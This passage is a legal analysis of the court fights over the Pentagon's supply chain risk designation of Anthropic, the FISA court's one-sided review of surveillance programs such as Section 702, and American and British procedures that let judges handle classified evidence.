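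Katsas concluded from the order of events that "[t]he nub of this dispute was contractual." Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage at length. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a large contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when the company finally rejected the "all lawful uses" clause. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology" because Hegseth also complained at length about the contract in the same post.

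Lin thought the timing showed the opposite. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone raising a supply chain concern. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the newspapers, and he and the president acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Under the Ninth Circuit's precedents, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech, and Lin held that it could not.

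The timing doesn't show whether the refusal or the criticism prompted the designation, because Amodei rejected the contract term and criticized the government in the same statement. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it favors Anthropic, because a company's manner toward the press has no obvious bearing on whether its software is safe. Lin also noticed a problem with the contractual explanation. The government told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If so, accepting the clause on February 27 would not have removed the danger, which makes it harder to believe that the refusal was the whole reason for the designation.

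Other evidence made Lin doubt that officials believed their own warning. Three days before ordering the designation, Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. Michael signed his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a more capable model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

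Lin concluded that the designation was arbitrary and capricious, the APA's term for a decision that an agency has not reasonably justified. She relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. Katsas treated Hegseth's post more like the hostile statements in *Trump v. Hawaii*, which did not matter much once the government had offered a plausible security reason. The Supreme Court has not said clearly how to reconcile these decisions when an official gives a security reason that looks invented.

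Some of the disagreement may come from what each court was reviewing. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Katsas's reasoning is strongest there, because a buyer can sensibly refuse to deal with a supplier that rejects an important term. Lin also reviewed the president's order to all agencies, including many with no security role, and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized that ban. Measures so much broader than the stated danger are a sign of another motive.

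Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security. She cited *Humanitarian Law Project*, a case the government had won, for the principle that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". At a hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not say yes or no.

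Lin did reject one claim, in which Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* to argue that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. She ruled that the company had not shown that he clearly lacked such power under the Constitution. Anthropic had more success challenging the reasons he and Hegseth gave for the order than challenging the president's authority over what agencies buy.

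### Whether the Pentagon could act first

Due process normally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something a person has a right to. Anthropic had a right to compete for federal contracts, though not to receive one, and Lin held that the government took that right away by labeling the company a security risk and barring it from federal work. An emergency can justify acting first, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before the government freezes it.

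Lin found no emergency. The Pentagon decides when it will deploy a new Claude model, so it had time to hear from Anthropic before accepting one. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued, and it could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about how much control it has over deployed models. Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps meant to prevent such mistakes. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, not by the official negotiating the contract. Hegseth was supposed to discuss less intrusive measures in his letters to Congress, but he only asserted that none were available.

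Katsas thought the procedure was fair. He wrote that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a chance to contest them. Section 4713 expressly allows later notice when an urgent security interest requires immediate action.

The urgency of the matter is open to doubt. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was banning it as a danger while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon could reply that replacing software in military systems takes time, and that it had good reason to stop adding more of Anthropic's software immediately. But those reasons support pausing new purchases, which would have left time to hear from the company before banning it.

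Lin drew support from the D.C. Circuit's own August ruling for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held that the Pentagon had to disclose its unclassified evidence and let Hesai respond before listing it, unless there was a specific need for urgency. Section 4713's exception for urgent cases may distinguish Anthropic's situation, but it would still be odd for a Chinese company on a military blacklist to be entitled to more warning than an American company with a Top Secret clearance.

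### The dissent and the appeals

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She concluded that section 4713 did not authorize the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide whether it violated the First Amendment. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

Her reason for dissenting avoids much of the argument over deference. A judge can accept that Pentagon officials sincerely distrusted Anthropic and know far more about war than any court, and still hold that Congress gave them this power to address a different kind of danger. The justices reasoned this way in *Youngstown*. Katsas instead treated weighing the risks from new technology as the defense secretary's job, and held that Hegseth had stayed within statutory and constitutional limits. Once a judge reads "supply chain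 risk" broadly enough to cover an unwelcome contract term, almost all the remaining questions depend on the executive's forecasts, which judges rarely reject.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban on federal use and on private business between Anthropic and military contractors.

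On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases is a small sample, and appeals courts rarely grant such requests. The Clearinghouse listed the case as open in mid-November.

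The government had appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit in April, without asking for an emergency stay. The parties then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Because a final judgment replaces a temporary order, the government would have to appeal the August ruling separately to overturn it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

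### An unusually easy case to bring

The government filed its entire administrative record on Lin's public docket, so she could quote Michael's memo and show how his account changed in his later sworn statements. On March 17 he warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he described only the risk from new versions. The government eventually told Lin that Anthropic's access to deployed models was not its real concern.

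Anthropic was also far better placed to sue than most people with a grievance against the Pentagon. It knew about its exclusion because the president and the defense secretary had announced it on social media. It could easily prove injury because more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm and it expected to lose billions of dollars of revenue. It could afford to fight in two courts at once, and 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it.

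Above all, Anthropic understood the technology better than the officials who had called it a threat. Lin could reject the claim about interference during an operation because Anthropic's staff explained under oath why it was wrong, and nobody contradicted them. In a dispute over a secret program, the judge might hear only from an official like Michael. Even with all these advantages, Anthropic persuaded one court and lost in the other.

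## The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and its one-sided record

Anthropic could correct a Pentagon official's mistake about its technology because it had witnesses to contradict him. But in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), the government is usually the only party. Congress created the court in 1978 to review spying inside the United States. Its judges routinely read classified files, so most of the obstacles that stop ordinary lawsuits don't arise. Nobody has to prove that the government spied on them, and the government has no reason to claim the state secrets privilege against judges who already have the secrets. The FISC's record is the best evidence of how well judges can supervise a secret program when they hear only the government's account, and it suggests what a similar court for AI might achieve.

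### Who takes part

The chief justice of the United States chooses the FISC's 11 judges from sitting federal trial judges. They serve up to seven years, keep their ordinary cases and take turns handling surveillance requests in Washington, usually for a week at a time. One judge normally decides each request, with help from the court's staff lawyers.

To get an order against a particular target, an agency first needs the attorney general's approval. In its application, it must identify or describe the target, give sworn facts showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone line or account to be monitored, and propose rules for handling what it collects about Americans. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and then the government must apply again.

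The target doesn't know about the application and has no lawyer at the court. The same is true when police seek a search warrant, but a suspect who is later charged can usually read the officer's sworn statement and challenge it. Most people watched under FISA never find out, and even in a prosecution the trial judge reads the application privately. Hardly anyone outside the government has ever been able to compare an application with the facts.

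The appeals process also favors the government, which can appeal a refusal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, a three-judge panel that the chief justice also selects, and then to the Supreme Court. If the judge approves an application, no one who objects is in a position to appeal. The Court of Review heard its first case only in 2002. However, a company can contest an order to assist with surveillance, and since 2015 FISC judges have been able to refer legal questions to the Court of Review themselves.

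The government does sometimes lose. In October 2018, FISC judge James Boasberg ruled that the FBI's procedures for searching Section 702 data were inadequate. According to The Intercept (2019), he found that improper searches might have violated the rights of millions of Americans. The government appealed and lost, and the FBI had to start recording why its agents searched for Americans' messages.

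### Approving a program instead of a target

Under Section 702, the judges approved rules for choosing targets, not individual targets. In January 2025, for example, the government asked the FISC to approve three certifications covering terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI (2025). The government also filed sworn statements from the heads of the intelligence agencies and each agency's procedures for choosing targets, limiting the use of information about Americans and searching the collected messages.

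The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) approved all three certifications on March 18. The judge had to decide whether the procedures complied with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, both as written and as the agencies were likely to apply them. To assess how the agencies were likely to apply them, the judge had to review the violations that the agencies had reported.

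The two kinds of review differ in scale. In 2025 the government had individual orders to conduct electronic surveillance on between 500 and 999 people, compared with nearly 350,000 targets under Section 702.

### How often the judges refuse

Critics who call the FISC a rubber stamp usually cite its approval rate. By the Justice Department's count, the government filed more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, and the judges refused about a dozen. The figures the federal courts have published since 2015 are very different.

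| Year and counting body | Requests counted | Granted unchanged | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, federal courts | 1,614 proposed | 1,147 (71%) | 391 (24%) | 50 (3%) | 26 (2%) |
| 2025, federal courts | 257 proposed | 157 (61%) | 82 (32%) | 15 (6%) | 3 (1%) |
| 2025, Justice Department | 250 final, for electronic surveillance | 242 (97%) | 8 (3%) | 0 | 0 |

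The 2017 total includes a somewhat wider range of requests, but the two counts for 2025 differ mainly because they count applications at different stages. The government must submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court's staff lawyers read the draft and raise questions, and a judge may signal that it will fail. The government can then add facts, narrow the request or drop it. The courts count these drafts, and they record a denial when the government withdraws one after such a warning. The Justice Department counts only final applications, most of which have already passed this review. Its older totals used the same method, so comparing them directly with the courts' recent figures exaggerates how much stricter the judges have become.

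The Department of Justice (2026) describes these exchanges as a "robust interaction" between the government and the court. Judge Reggie Walton, then the FISC's presiding judge, made the same argument to the Senate in 2013. He reported that 24.4 percent of the requests submitted in one three-month period had changed substantially because of the court's questions or actions. He also noted that judges had refused only five of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012, although few people accuse those judges of approving applications automatically.

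Walton's reply shows that the judges and their staff read the applications and often demand changes. It doesn't show how important the changes are, because the public can't see the drafts. A change might protect thousands of people or only add a reporting deadline. A low refusal rate may also mean that government lawyers have learned what the judges will accept. Above all, these statistics can't show whether the government has told the judges the truth, or whether the judges have interpreted the law correctly.

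### The secret reading behind bulk phone records

In May 2006 a FISC judge first approved the bulk phone records program that the Second Circuit held unlawful nine years later in *ACLU v. Clapper*. The judge wrote no opinion explaining how the records of millions of people under no suspicion could be "relevant" to an investigation. Other judges renewed the order more than 30 times. None of them wrote a full justification under the Patriot Act until August 2013, after Snowden's leak.

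The lack of an opponent does not fully explain the mistake. The trial judge in the ACLU's case, William Pauley, also heard both sides and ruled for the government. But the ACLU could appeal his decision, and the public could read his reasons. For seven years, nobody affected by the FISC's decisions could do either.

The judges learned that the NSA was breaking their rules for the phone records only when the government told them in January 2009. The NSA had been comparing new records every day with an alert list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. It had also been describing the list incorrectly to the judges since 2006. In response, Judge Walton required the NSA to get approval for each search, a restriction that lasted several months.

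### The Carter Page applications

The FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, is the best-documented failure of factual review. Four FISC judges each approved an order against him between October 2016 and June 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications.

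The CIA had told the FBI that Page had been an approved contact of the agency and had given it information about Russian intelligence officers. The FBI left this out of its surveillance applications, although it made some of his dealings with Russians look more innocent. An FBI lawyer later altered an email to say that Page had not been a CIA source, and pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two orders lacked a sufficient basis. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance.

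The four judges could not easily have noticed the omission, because the applications were persuasive on their own. Page could have pointed it out at once, but telling him about the applications would have defeated the purpose of the surveillance. A lawyer with a security clearance might have asked whether any other agency knew Page, but would still have depended on the FBI to answer honestly.

Horowitz then checked 29 other applications to see whether such errors were common. The FBI is supposed to keep a file of documents supporting every fact in an application. In March 2020 he reported that the FBI could not find the files for four of the applications, and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or facts without adequate support. In his final audit in 2021, he found more than 400 failures to follow the filing rules. The Justice Department identified 209 factual errors in the 29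 applications and judged only four of them material.

That result is less alarming than the Page case, but the audit mostly checked whether the FBI could support what it had written. It was not designed to find information that agents had left out, which was the most serious problem in Page's applications. The department also decided for itself which errors were material, which is another reason for caution.

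### What the judges caught in 2025 and 2026

The FISC can still be a serious obstacle when a defect is visible in the government's filings. In January 2025, a judge refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique under an individual order. According to ODNI (2025), which published the opinion that July, the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each place or account the technique would cover. The Justice Department's figures for 2025 show no such refusal, possibly because the government had submitted the application in 2024.

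The next month, a FISC judge ruled that the procedures for searching and handling data collected under a new Section 702 certification violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The certification, aimed at the international drug trade, allowed agencies to target foreigners with no connection to any foreign power if they were likely to discuss drug trafficking. The judge thought this would bring in many messages with no intelligence value, some of them concerning Americans, as well as evidence of ordinary drug crimes, and found that the procedures did not adequately protect the Americans involved.

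The judges have had more trouble learning what the agencies' software does. In the March 2025 opinion, the FISC described an FBI tool that let agents select a case or account, see a list of people who had communicated with a target and open those people's messages. Justice Department lawyers eventually concluded that selecting a person from the list was a new search of the raw data, not a way of sorting earlier results. If that person was American, the agent should have followed stricter rules. The department lacked the data to determine how many past searches had broken those rules. The FBI turned the tool off, and the court approved the program for another year.

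According to the same opinion, a software error caused the FBI to improperly keep more than 72 million items, including emails and chat messages. The judge also rejected the government's assurance that certain automated NSA searches were lawful, because it was insufficiently supported, and demanded more information. So the judge was willing to challenge the agencies, but depended on them to disclose the problems first.

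The problem with filtering tools returned a year later. On March 17, 2026, the FISC renewed the program again but objected to tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies were using. The opinion is still secret. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the judge told the agencies to redesign the tools, because narrowing results to an American's messages turns a search for a foreigner into a search for that American. According to official talking points, the government had until April 16 to appeal or fix the problem.

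The tools also make the official statistics hard to trust. The March 2025 opinion reported that 171 of 19,364 FBI searches (0.9 percent) in one set of audits had violated the search standard, compared with 4.2 percent in an earlier review. The FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) points out that the FBI neither counted nor audited searches made with the first tool, and argues that the 2025 totals are also incomplete.

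Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote that there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since Congress adopted 56 reforms in 2024. This may be true, and the known violations could all be honest mistakes about how software works, but reviewers cannot check unrecorded searches for abuse. The reforms may have greatly reduced improper searches, though the published numbers probably overstate the reduction.

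### Outside advisers since 2015

In 2015, after the phone records scandal, Congress required the FISC to maintain a panel of outside advisers, lawyers and technical experts with security clearances who are known as amici curiae ("friends of the court"). A judge must appoint one when a request raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, the federal courts must publish the name of everyone appointed and the number of times a judge decided against an appointment.

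The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 made appointing amici the normal practice in yearly Section 702 reviews too. Drawing on the Page case, the act also requires a court-designated lawyer to write an analysis of the weaknesses in applications for electronic surveillance of Americans. The same judge must now handle renewals where practicable, so that one person can notice when the government's account changes.

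Amici seem to help most with legal questions. One took part in the January 2025 case in which the judge refused the FBI's technique, and two advised on the drug certification. But they don't represent the target, they can't appeal, and the judge decides what they address. In the 2025 renewal, the judge mainly asked the two amici how the government's broad reading of a new provision on drugs would affect the procedures. They agreed that the procedures satisfied the Fourth Amendment under the court's earlier decisions. Amici are no more able than the judge to discover a fact or search tool that an agency hasn't disclosed.

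### The opinion that the government has not released

The 2015 law also requires the government to review significant FISC opinions for declassification and publish as much of them as it can. The Justice Department must send classified copies to the relevant committees of Congress within 45 days. The 2024 act added a 180-day limit on the declassification review. The government released the March 2025 opinion after 178 days, with the FBI system's name and much else blacked out.

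The March 2026 opinion has not been released. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, asked for it by May 15 so that senators could read it before voting on Section 702. The administration ignored their request, according to Sen. Ron Wyden's office (*Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*). In June, Wyden, a Democrat on the committee who has read the opinion, urged other senators to read his classified summary of it. In the public part of that appeal, he said the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans (Wyden, 2026).

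The 180 days ran out on September 13 (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded an explanation by November 6, according to VPNLab.io's (2026) summary of a WIRED report. The privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act on November 24.

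The government may have good reasons to conceal technical details of the filters. Those reasons would justify redactions, but it is hard to see how they would justify withholding all of the legal reasoning, since officials published an account of the first tool in 2025. EPIC's suit could force the government to respond, but the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified material, and judges usually defer to officials about what disclosure would reveal. The FISC has given outsiders little help in getting its opinions. The ACLU asked it for older ones and lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021, with Justices Gorsuch and Sotomayor dissenting.

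Wyden has also warned for years about a separate secret interpretation of Section 702. Schneier's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (2026) quotes his prediction that Americans will be "stunned" that it took so long to declassify. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that this warning concerns a different classified opinion from the March ruling, though some reporters confused the two. Outsiders can't tell whether his alarm is justified without seeing the text, but his similar warnings before Snowden's leaks turned out to be right.

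### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it briefly while members argued over whether agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. The trial judge in *Hasbajrami* had already ruled against the government on that question. Support among Democrats then collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Congress passed no further extension, and the law's automatic repeal took effect on June 12.

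Collection did not stop, because existing approvals and orders to companies remain valid until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the FISC still supervises the program and can hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply. The companies also keep their protection from lawsuits by customers. In 2008 the FISC ruled that it could enforce an order issued under an earlier surveillance law even after that law expired, so a company that resisted now would probably lose. Until the current approval expires on March 17, 2027, the legal basis for the whole program is an opinion that the public can't read.

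In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger troops abroad and people in the United States. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to add a renewal to the annual defense authorization bill before the new Congress takes office in January. Himes also favors acting before then, because he expects the incoming Democratic majorities to insist on "a very different 702". Wyden opposes any renewal without major reforms, and more than 25 civil society groups object to using the defense bill to avoid a full debate.

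Negotiators had not settled the matter by November 18, and no renewal had been reported by early December. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual FISC order for each target after March 17. That would be a drastic change for a program with so many targets. For most of them, the government could lawfully get an order only by showing that the target was an agent of a foreign power. In June Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order might leave out the FISC, although companies could reasonably doubt that a president can compel their help without a statute.

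## Procedures that let judges use classified evidence

The FISC's judges can read secret files but seldom hear from anyone who might contradict the government. Other American courts also handle classified evidence, and in some of them the government's opponent has a lawyer who can see part of it. The government can nearly always keep a secret if it insists, but under some of these procedures judges can penalize it for refusing to disclose, and occasionally it loses the whole case.

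### Secrets in criminal trials

Before 1980, a defendant who had worked in intelligence could threaten to reveal secrets at trial, hoping that prosecutors would drop the charges. Some defendants were bluffing and others needed the secrets to defend themselves, but prosecutors could not be sure before trial which secrets the judge would let a defendant use. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) in 1980 so that judges would decide this in advance.

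The judge can see all the evidence and needs no security clearance. Defense lawyers usually need one to participate fully, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024). Judges have appointed cleared counsel when a defendant's own lawyer could not get a clearance, and have sometimes let a lawyer read evidence that the client could not. A Justice Department security officer guards the material for the court and acts "in a neutral capacity," according to the rules printed with the U.S. Code's *Classified Information Procedures Act* (2014).

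When prosecutors give evidence to the defense, they can ask the judge ex parte to let them delete classified passages, summarize them or admit the facts they would prove. A defendant who wants to use classified information in court must say so in writing beforehand. The judge then decides, in a closed hearing if the attorney general asks for one, whether the information is relevant and admissible. If it is, the government can propose a substitute. For example, if a defendant says that a CIA officer in a particular city told him to ship weapons, the government might admit that an American official told him to, without naming the officer or the city. The judge must accept a substitute that gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

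If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure. The judge must then stop the defendant from using the information and normally dismiss the charges. If dismissal would not serve justice, the judge can choose a smaller penalty, such as dropping some of the charges or deciding the disputed fact against the government. The government can appeal before the penalty takes effect, and can allow the disclosure if it loses.

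Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, avoided trial this way in November 1989. An independent prosecutor had charged him with lying about the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and helped rebels in Nicaragua. The judge found the proposed substitutes inadequate, and Attorney General Richard Thornburgh refused to release information about CIA stations and projects. The judge could not make Thornburgh disclose the secrets, so he dismissed the case.

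No statute gives civil judges this power, and the Congressional Research Service notes that civil courts have no uniform procedures for classified evidence. Reagan (2013) is more optimistic, reporting in *Keeping Government Secrets*, a Federal Judicial Center guide for judges, that civil courts and the government follow procedures similar to CIPA's. They sometimes do, especially when both sides already know the secret. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), one of Reagan's examples, an inventor wanted payment for an invention the government had kept secret, and the Second Circuit thought a closed trial would be feasible. But the government may not cooperate when a civil judge improvises such a procedure.

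In *Horn v. Huddle*, the drug agent's wiretapping suit, Judge Lamberth refused in 2004 to borrow CIPA's procedures. After the D.C. Circuit revived the case, he ruled in August 2009 that he would use them. He also rejected the government's argument that it alone could decide whether lawyers with clearances needed to see particular secrets. The government appealed, then settled for $3 million, so the appeals court never decided whether he was right.

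### Lawyers who know more than their clients

After *Boumediene*, Guantanamo prisoners could bring habeas corpus petitions, which ask a judge to decide whether a detention is lawful. Much of the government's evidence was classified. The D.C. Circuit (2020) described the rules for Abdulsalam al-Hela, a Yemeni whom the United States had held since 2002. He could read an unclassified summary of the government's case and a few excerpts from other documents. His lawyers could read most of the classified evidence under a protective order. The government could withhold the most sensitive material even from his lawyers if the judge read it alone and agreed to withhold it.

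The government can withhold classified evidence from a detainee's lawyers if it persuades the judge ex parte that they don't need it. If the judge disagrees, the government can either show the lawyers the evidence or stop relying on it. Without the evidence, it may lose the case, because it has to justify the detention.

Cleared counsel can challenge a translation, compare two reports from the same informant or point out that a source had reason to lie. They are much less useful when only the client knows the facts that could rebut the evidence. If a secret report places him in a certain town on a certain day, his lawyer may be unable to ask where he was that day, because the question would reveal what the report says, and so she may never learn that he has a good alibi.

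Al-Hela argued that this violated due process. A panel ruled against him in 2020, holding that the Due Process Clause did not protect him at Guantanamo. The full court threw out that judgment because it had usually assumed the clause applied without deciding the question (D.C. Circuit, 2023). It again assumed the clause applied and found the procedures adequate. According to the opinion on FindLaw, every judge rejected his procedural claim, though some did so because they thought the clause gave him no protection.

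### The boat-strikes memo

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. The requester does not have to show that the records concern her, so she avoids most standing problems. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges in these cases could not review whether a record was properly classified. Congress gave them that power the next year, over President Ford's veto. The judge may now read the record in camera, while the requester and her lawyers see it only if the judge orders its release. An agency that defies such an order risks contempt. In practice, judges often accept the agency's detailed sworn explanation without reading the record.

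In a current case, the ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights are seeking a secret memo on whether military strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs are lawful. American forces began the strikes in the Caribbean in September 2025 and later extended them to the Pacific. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch generally treats as binding, issued the memo three days after the first strike. The two groups requested it that October and sued in December. According to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), the strikes had killed 234 people by September 2026.

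The government withheld the whole memo, arguing that it was classified, that the National Security Act protected it and that three legal privileges covered it. In *Opinion & Order*, Engelmayer (2026), the federal judge in New York who heard the case, described his September 30 ruling after the government asked him to reconsider part of it. He had rejected the privileges for lawyers' advice and internal deliberation because the Pentagon had adopted the memo as its "working law", which an agency can't keep secret by calling it advice. He held that the third privilege, which protects communications with the president, might cover the entire memo. The government would lose this protection, though, if it had passed the memo to people outside the president's close circle for other purposes.

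The Pentagon's top lawyer had sworn that only a limited number of senior officials and their lawyers had read the Pentagon's copy of the memo. Engelmayer thought this raised more questions than it answered. He ordered the government to give him the memo and a list of everyone who had seen it, with dates and reasons. The government handed over the memo but objected to the list. It argued that sharing a document inside the executive branch can never waive the privilege, and that a judge who demanded such a list would violate the separation of powers. On October 27, Engelmayer called both arguments "baseless" and noted that if the government's account was true, the list would give it "a straightforward path to victory".

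The government filed another sworn declaration on November 10, and the judge issued a further order about it a week later. The filings in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, which run to November 18, include no final ruling and no release of the memo. The ACLU called the September order a huge step. That is fair for secret law in general but overstates the progress toward releasing this memo, since the remaining privilege could still protect all of it. The order also concerned privilege, not classification. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) notes that the administration had said release would affect national security, and the government could still rely on that. Even if the plaintiffs win, they will get only a document, and the judge in this case can't decide whether the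 strikes are lawful.

### Records that go only to the judge

Some statutes require the government to send its classified evidence to the judge ex parte. One such rule covers Section 4713, under which the Pentagon excluded Claude. A company that challenges its exclusion in the D.C. Circuit gets the unclassified record, apart from privileged or otherwise protected material. The classified part goes only to the judges, who can rely on it to uphold the decision. Congress enacted a similar rule in 2018 for the committee that reviews foreign investments, though that rule applies only if the court finds the protected information necessary to resolve the case. The president's own decision to block an investment is exempt from judicial review.

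Neither rule provides for cleared counsel. Companies have done better by relying on due process. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had to sell its interest in wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should first have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The same court held much the same for Hesai in 2026.

It is unclear whether the state secrets privilege still applies under these rules. If it does, the government could keep a document even from the judge. *FBI v. Fazaga* held that FISA's procedure for secret review does not displace the privilege, which suggests that it still applies here. But FISA never mentions the privilege, while the supply chain statute includes information "subject to privilege" in what the judge receives, so Congress evidently expected judges to read some privileged material.

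The government has little reason to hide evidence that helps its case from a judge who will read it alone. The conflict would come if a company asked for evidence unhelpful to the government, such as an intelligence assessment that found the company's software harmless. Under *Reynolds*, neither side can use privileged evidence, while the newer statutes allow the government to win a case with secret evidence. If officials could choose between the two, they could show the judge the assessments that damage the company's case and claim the privilege over the rest. A court should be reluctant to allow that, but no Supreme Court decision prevents it.

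### Kaspersky and the missing half of a record

Most agency decisions fall under the APA, which tells judges to review the "whole record" but does not explain what to do if part of it is secret. The Kaspersky case came close to testing this. The Department of Homeland Security ordered the Russian company's antivirus software removed from federal computers because it feared Moscow could use the software to get into them. It made the order final in December 2017, after Kaspersky had replied with its own evidence. But Congress also banned the software, which let a trial judge and the D.C. Circuit rule against the company in 2018 without deciding whether the department's evidence was good enough.

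A judge could have looked only at the unclassified part, since the department said it had relied on that. This approach is simple and holds the agency to reasons the company can answer. But officials who have read a damning secret report may not bother to build a strong public case, so a sound decision could look arbitrary. They may also have seen secret evidence in the company's favor, which the judge would not consider.

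The judge could instead read the secret evidence privately, even without a statute that provides for it. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit read classified evidence that two Saudi pilots could not see, then upheld the government's decision to revoke their licenses because it considered them security threats. For a company that wants a ruling, this is probably better than dismissal under *Molerio*, because the judge at least checks that the secret evidence exists and supports the order. But it works only if the government submits the complete file and doesn't claim the privilege over part of it.

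### Britain's special advocates

Britain allows secret evidence in ordinary damages suits. Binyam Mohamed, who lost his American case in *Jeppesen*, also joined other former Guantanamo prisoners in suing the British government over its alleged part in their mistreatment. The government wanted the judge to consider secret evidence in their absence. It settled in November 2010, and the next year, in *Al Rawi v. Security Service*, the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges could not create such a procedure for a damages trial without Parliament's approval. Parliament authorized the procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

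Under the act, a judge can allow a closed material procedure if a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security and the procedure would serve the "fair and effective administration of justice". The government presents its secret evidence in a closed hearing, without the other party or that party's lawyers. The attorney general appoints a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, to represent the excluded party's interests at the hearing. The advocate can cross-examine witnesses and argue for more disclosure. FISC amici, by contrast, assist the judge and don't do this for a particular target. Once the special advocate has read the secret material, she can't discuss the case with the excluded party without the court's permission.

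The government can refuse to hand over material that the judge thinks it should disclose, but the judge can then stop it from relying on the material, or make it concede a point that the material would have helped the other side to prove. These powers resemble those under CIPA, except that a British judge can use them in a suit for damages. Part of the court's judgment may be secret, so a claimant can lose without learning why.

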